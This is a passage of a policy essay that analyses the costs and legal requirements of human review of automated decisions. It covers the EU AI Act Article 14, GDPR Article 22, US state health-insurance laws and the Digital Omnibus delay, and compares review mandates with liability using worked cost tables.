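In the bottom row, the checks cost $198,000 a day. The other $725,000 comes from 9.9 million decisions that are no longer made, each of which would have been worth more than two cents but less than $2.02 to somebody, such as whether a customer's photograph is fit to display. To be worthwhile, the duty would have to prevent about $9.32 of harm per check, rather than the $2.00 each check costs. This figure leaves out any harm the missing decisions would have done, which counts in the duty's favour. Exempting decisions with little at stake would avoid most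 of the loss.

The duty can also stop firms from automating work. If a clerk can rule on a simple claim in three minutes, her time costs $2.00, while a machine ruling with a three-minute human check costs $2.02. If the ruling would take her ten minutes, automating it still saves $4.65, even with the check.

### What the laws require

Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and credit. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output in any particular situation and stop it. Oversight measures must suit the level of risk. One supervisor for a million decisions might satisfy this, so the article doesn't set a cost per decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but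 not deciding home insurance claims, such as those for flooded kitchens.

Article 14 does require a check every time for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, who are the most obvious users.

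Article 14 does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's statement on its final vote.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person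 ask for human intervention. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal guide, treats the article as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. So a firm that can't use an exception needs a person in every such decision, while a firm that can use one has to provide a review only when someone asks for it.

American states regulate health insurers more directly. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in effect since January 2025, bars software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, and leaves that decision to a licensed clinician. Since July 2026, Arizona's House Bill 2175 has required a medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent judgement. Software may still approve care by itself.

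The next table applies these rules to the $2.00 check, though a check by a doctor would cost more. It assumes that an insurer refuses 10% of claims and that 5% of the people it refuses ask for a review, the share Cigna expected to appeal.

| Rule | What it requires | Applies | Average review cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most high-risk systems | Ability to override and stop the system | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No fixed amount |
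| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Two people confirm each match before anyone acts on it | From December 2027 | $4.00 |
| GDPR, where an exception allows automation | Review on request | Since May 2018 | $0.01 |
| California and Arizona | A clinician decides each refusal on medical grounds | Since January 2025 and July 2026 | $0.20 |

Review on request costs so little that competition is unlikely to remove it, but it helps only people who suspect a mistake and ask. The state rules require review where a mistake would hurt the patient, but they also make refusing a claim more expensive than paying it. Cigna used to pay small claims for that reason.

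### Signing instead of checking

Even if the law requires human review, firms can still gain a cost advantage by making it shorter. A firm whose reviewers sign each decision in 1.2 seconds, as Cigna's doctors did, spends 1.3 cents on review, while a full three-minute review costs $2.00. The firm's total cost is 3.3 cents per decision, so a rival that does the full review pays about 61 times as much. Without a legal duty, the rival would pay 101 times as much as a firm that skipped review.

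Lawmakers have tried to prevent token review through definitions. Under the UK's version of the GDPR, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee pass the score on. These definitions matter only if a regulator can tell a real check from a token one. It could ask for the time spent on each decision, which some insurers already record, or plant known errors among the cases and count how many the reviewers catch. Signing off without checking would be less likely to satisfy a minimum catch rate than a rule that someone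 must review each decision, and firms could still use tools that shorten the check.

Penalties also have to keep up with what firms save by skipping review. Suppose a law required a full check on every decision and carried the GDPR's highest fine, €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A firm that sold 100 million decisions a year at $2.02 each would have a turnover of $202 million, so its maximum fine would be €20 million. It would save about $199 million a year by signing off on decisions without checking them, about ten times the fine, even if the regulator always caught it. An insurer with billions in premiums would face a much larger maximum fine, because 4% of its turnover would exceed €20 million.

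*Regulating AI Agents* argues that governments currently struggle to provide the technical expertise and money needed to supervise agents. It also warns that AI companies' large role in writing the standards that spell out their duties could weaken those duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI weakened one rule relevant to reviewers' competence. The AI Act had required firms to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but firms now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

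### Firms and work that move

A firm can't avoid the AI Act by moving abroad if its customers are in Europe. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that the Act covers providers that sell into the EU, wherever they are based, and systems whose output people use there. An insurer in Texas that uses AI to decide claims in Spain would face the same requirements as a Spanish one.

The Act also binds firms based in the EU that use high-risk systems, which puts them at a disadvantage when they compete outside the EU. If it required a check on every decision, a French company screening job applicants for a Brazilian client would spend $2.02 per applicant, while a rival in a country without the duty would spend $0.02. The French firm would lose the business or move that work out of the EU. Duties that depend on where the customer lives are therefore safer from foreign competition than duties that depend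 on where the firm is based.

A firm can stay in the country and hire reviewers abroad. At $4 an hour, the same three minutes of review cost 20 cents, and the saving from skipping review falls by nine-tenths. That makes the duty easier to keep, provided the cheaper reviewers catch as many errors. Rules that require a licensed clinician limit this option.

The American state laws leave out many workers, because more than half of those with health cover through an employer are in plans their employer funds itself, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

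### Pressure to loosen the rules

People gain more from repealing a review duty as machines get cheaper, although the saving per check stays at $2.00. In the market described earlier, buyers would gain $139,000 a day from repeal when the machine cost is $2.00 and $923,000 when it is $0.02. But each buyer would gain little, and competing firms would pass their savings on, so the sellers of computing may have the most reason to lobby. When the machine cost is $0.02, repeal would raise their earnings in this market from about $2,000 a day to the whole $200,000, nearly all of which goes to reviewers under the duty.

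Recent European lawmaking has both added and eased AI rules. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus package, covering AI, data protection and cookies, in November 2025, and that it was pitched as saving €5 billion by 2029. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament passed the AI part by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have started.

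This is weak evidence that the cost of human review drove the delay. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow national preparations, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law did not change the text of Article 14, but it made the review duty apply to fewer systems by narrowing what counts as high-risk. For instance, it excluded systems meant only for convenience, efficiency or user assistance from the definition of a safety component.

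Article 22 of the GDPR has held up better. The Commission's proposal would have let a firm treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would stop being a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states then removed the change from a compromise draft. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* credits the removal to concerns raised by campaigners, academics and data protection authorities. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* summarizes its provisions on personal data, AI training and cookies, and lists no change to Article 22. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), so the article could still change in the negotiations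 that follow.

### The case against mandates

A check also causes delay. If a three-minute check costs $2 and the customer loses $10 by waiting a day for it, the delay costs five times as much as the check. The California and Arizona laws largely avoid this problem for patients whose care the software approves, because those approvals can take effect at once.

A more serious objection is that reviewers may make decisions worse. Suppose the machine is wrong on 0.3% of claims, and reviewers correct half of those errors but also overturn 0.2% of the correct decisions. Reviewed decisions are then wrong about 0.35% of the time, and the law makes customers pay $2.00 for a less accurate decision. Meta says its models make fewer mistakes than its moderators, which suggests that such cases will become more common.

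Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, made several objections to the draft of Article 14. People can't evaluate every output of a large system, so they would have to rely on samples, which easily miss rare but serious errors. They may also react too slowly to prevent harm, and judging disturbing content can damage their mental health. Good oversight may need experts, whose time is valuable elsewhere. The objection about volume is stronger against a duty to check every decision, which Article 14 as adopted doesn't impose. Kretschmer and colleagues accept that a supervisor who can stop a system is useful against recurring faults.

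Accuracy isn't the only reason to require a person, though. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects Article 22 to human dignity and describes its purpose as protecting people from becoming the "mere object of a machine decision". On that view, greater accuracy alone doesn't justify removing the person, and the same is true for anyone who values reviewers because they can refuse to carry out an AI system's decisions. But lawmakers with either aim should be open that customers may be paying for something other than fewer mistakes.

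### Making firms pay for errors

Kretschmer and colleagues would rely on liability instead, holding firms responsible for harmful outcomes but letting them choose how to prevent those outcomes. Responsibility would depend on where the fault comes from and whether the system keeps changing. For a system that is deployed once, such as a camera that reads number plates at a car park, the developer would be liable for harm caused by a change in plate design, and the operator for harm caused by drivers using fake plates. If a system keeps learning from its users, both would be liable for harm from people who manipulate it. An insurer and the supplier of its constantly updated model would therefore share liability if claimants learned to word their claims to fool it.

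The EU has adopted only one of the two liability directives it was considering when Kretschmer and colleagues wrote. The Commission withdrew the other, which would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI. Member states have to apply the adopted one, the new Product Liability Directive, to new products from 9 December 2026. It covers software, but only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't compensate a family for a wrongly refused insurance claim.

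Full liability would give firms a reason to reduce errors, but not necessarily to employ reviewers. In the following illustration, a firm pays $5,000 for every error. The machine errs on 0.3% of decisions. A reviewer catches half of those errors, and spending ten times as much on computing prevents half of them.

| What the firm buys | Computing | Review | Expected compensation | Total per decision |
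|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | $0.02 | none | $15.00 | $15.02 |
| A human check | $0.02 | $2.00 | $7.50 | $9.52 |
| 10 times the computing | $0.20 | none | $7.50 | $7.70 |
| 10 times the computing and a check | $0.20 | $2.00 | $3.75 | $5.95 |
| 100 times the computing | $2.00 | none | $3.75 | $5.75 |
| 100 times the computing and a check | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.88 | $5.88 |

For a firm that pays for all the harm it does, the cheapest choice is to use a hundred times the computing and no reviewer. A legal duty to review would add only 13 cents to its cost, because catching errors saves the firm most of what it pays the reviewer. If the firm had to pay for only a tenth of the harm, its cheapest choice would be ten times the computing, at $0.95 in all, and the duty would add $1.63. The firm would then have a much stronger reason to let reviewers sign without checking, or to lobby against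 the rule. Liability and mandates therefore work better together than the debate between them suggests, at least while the machine makes enough errors for a reviewer to find. As those errors disappear, the duty adds closer to the full $2.00 cost of the review, even for a firm that pays for all the harm it does.
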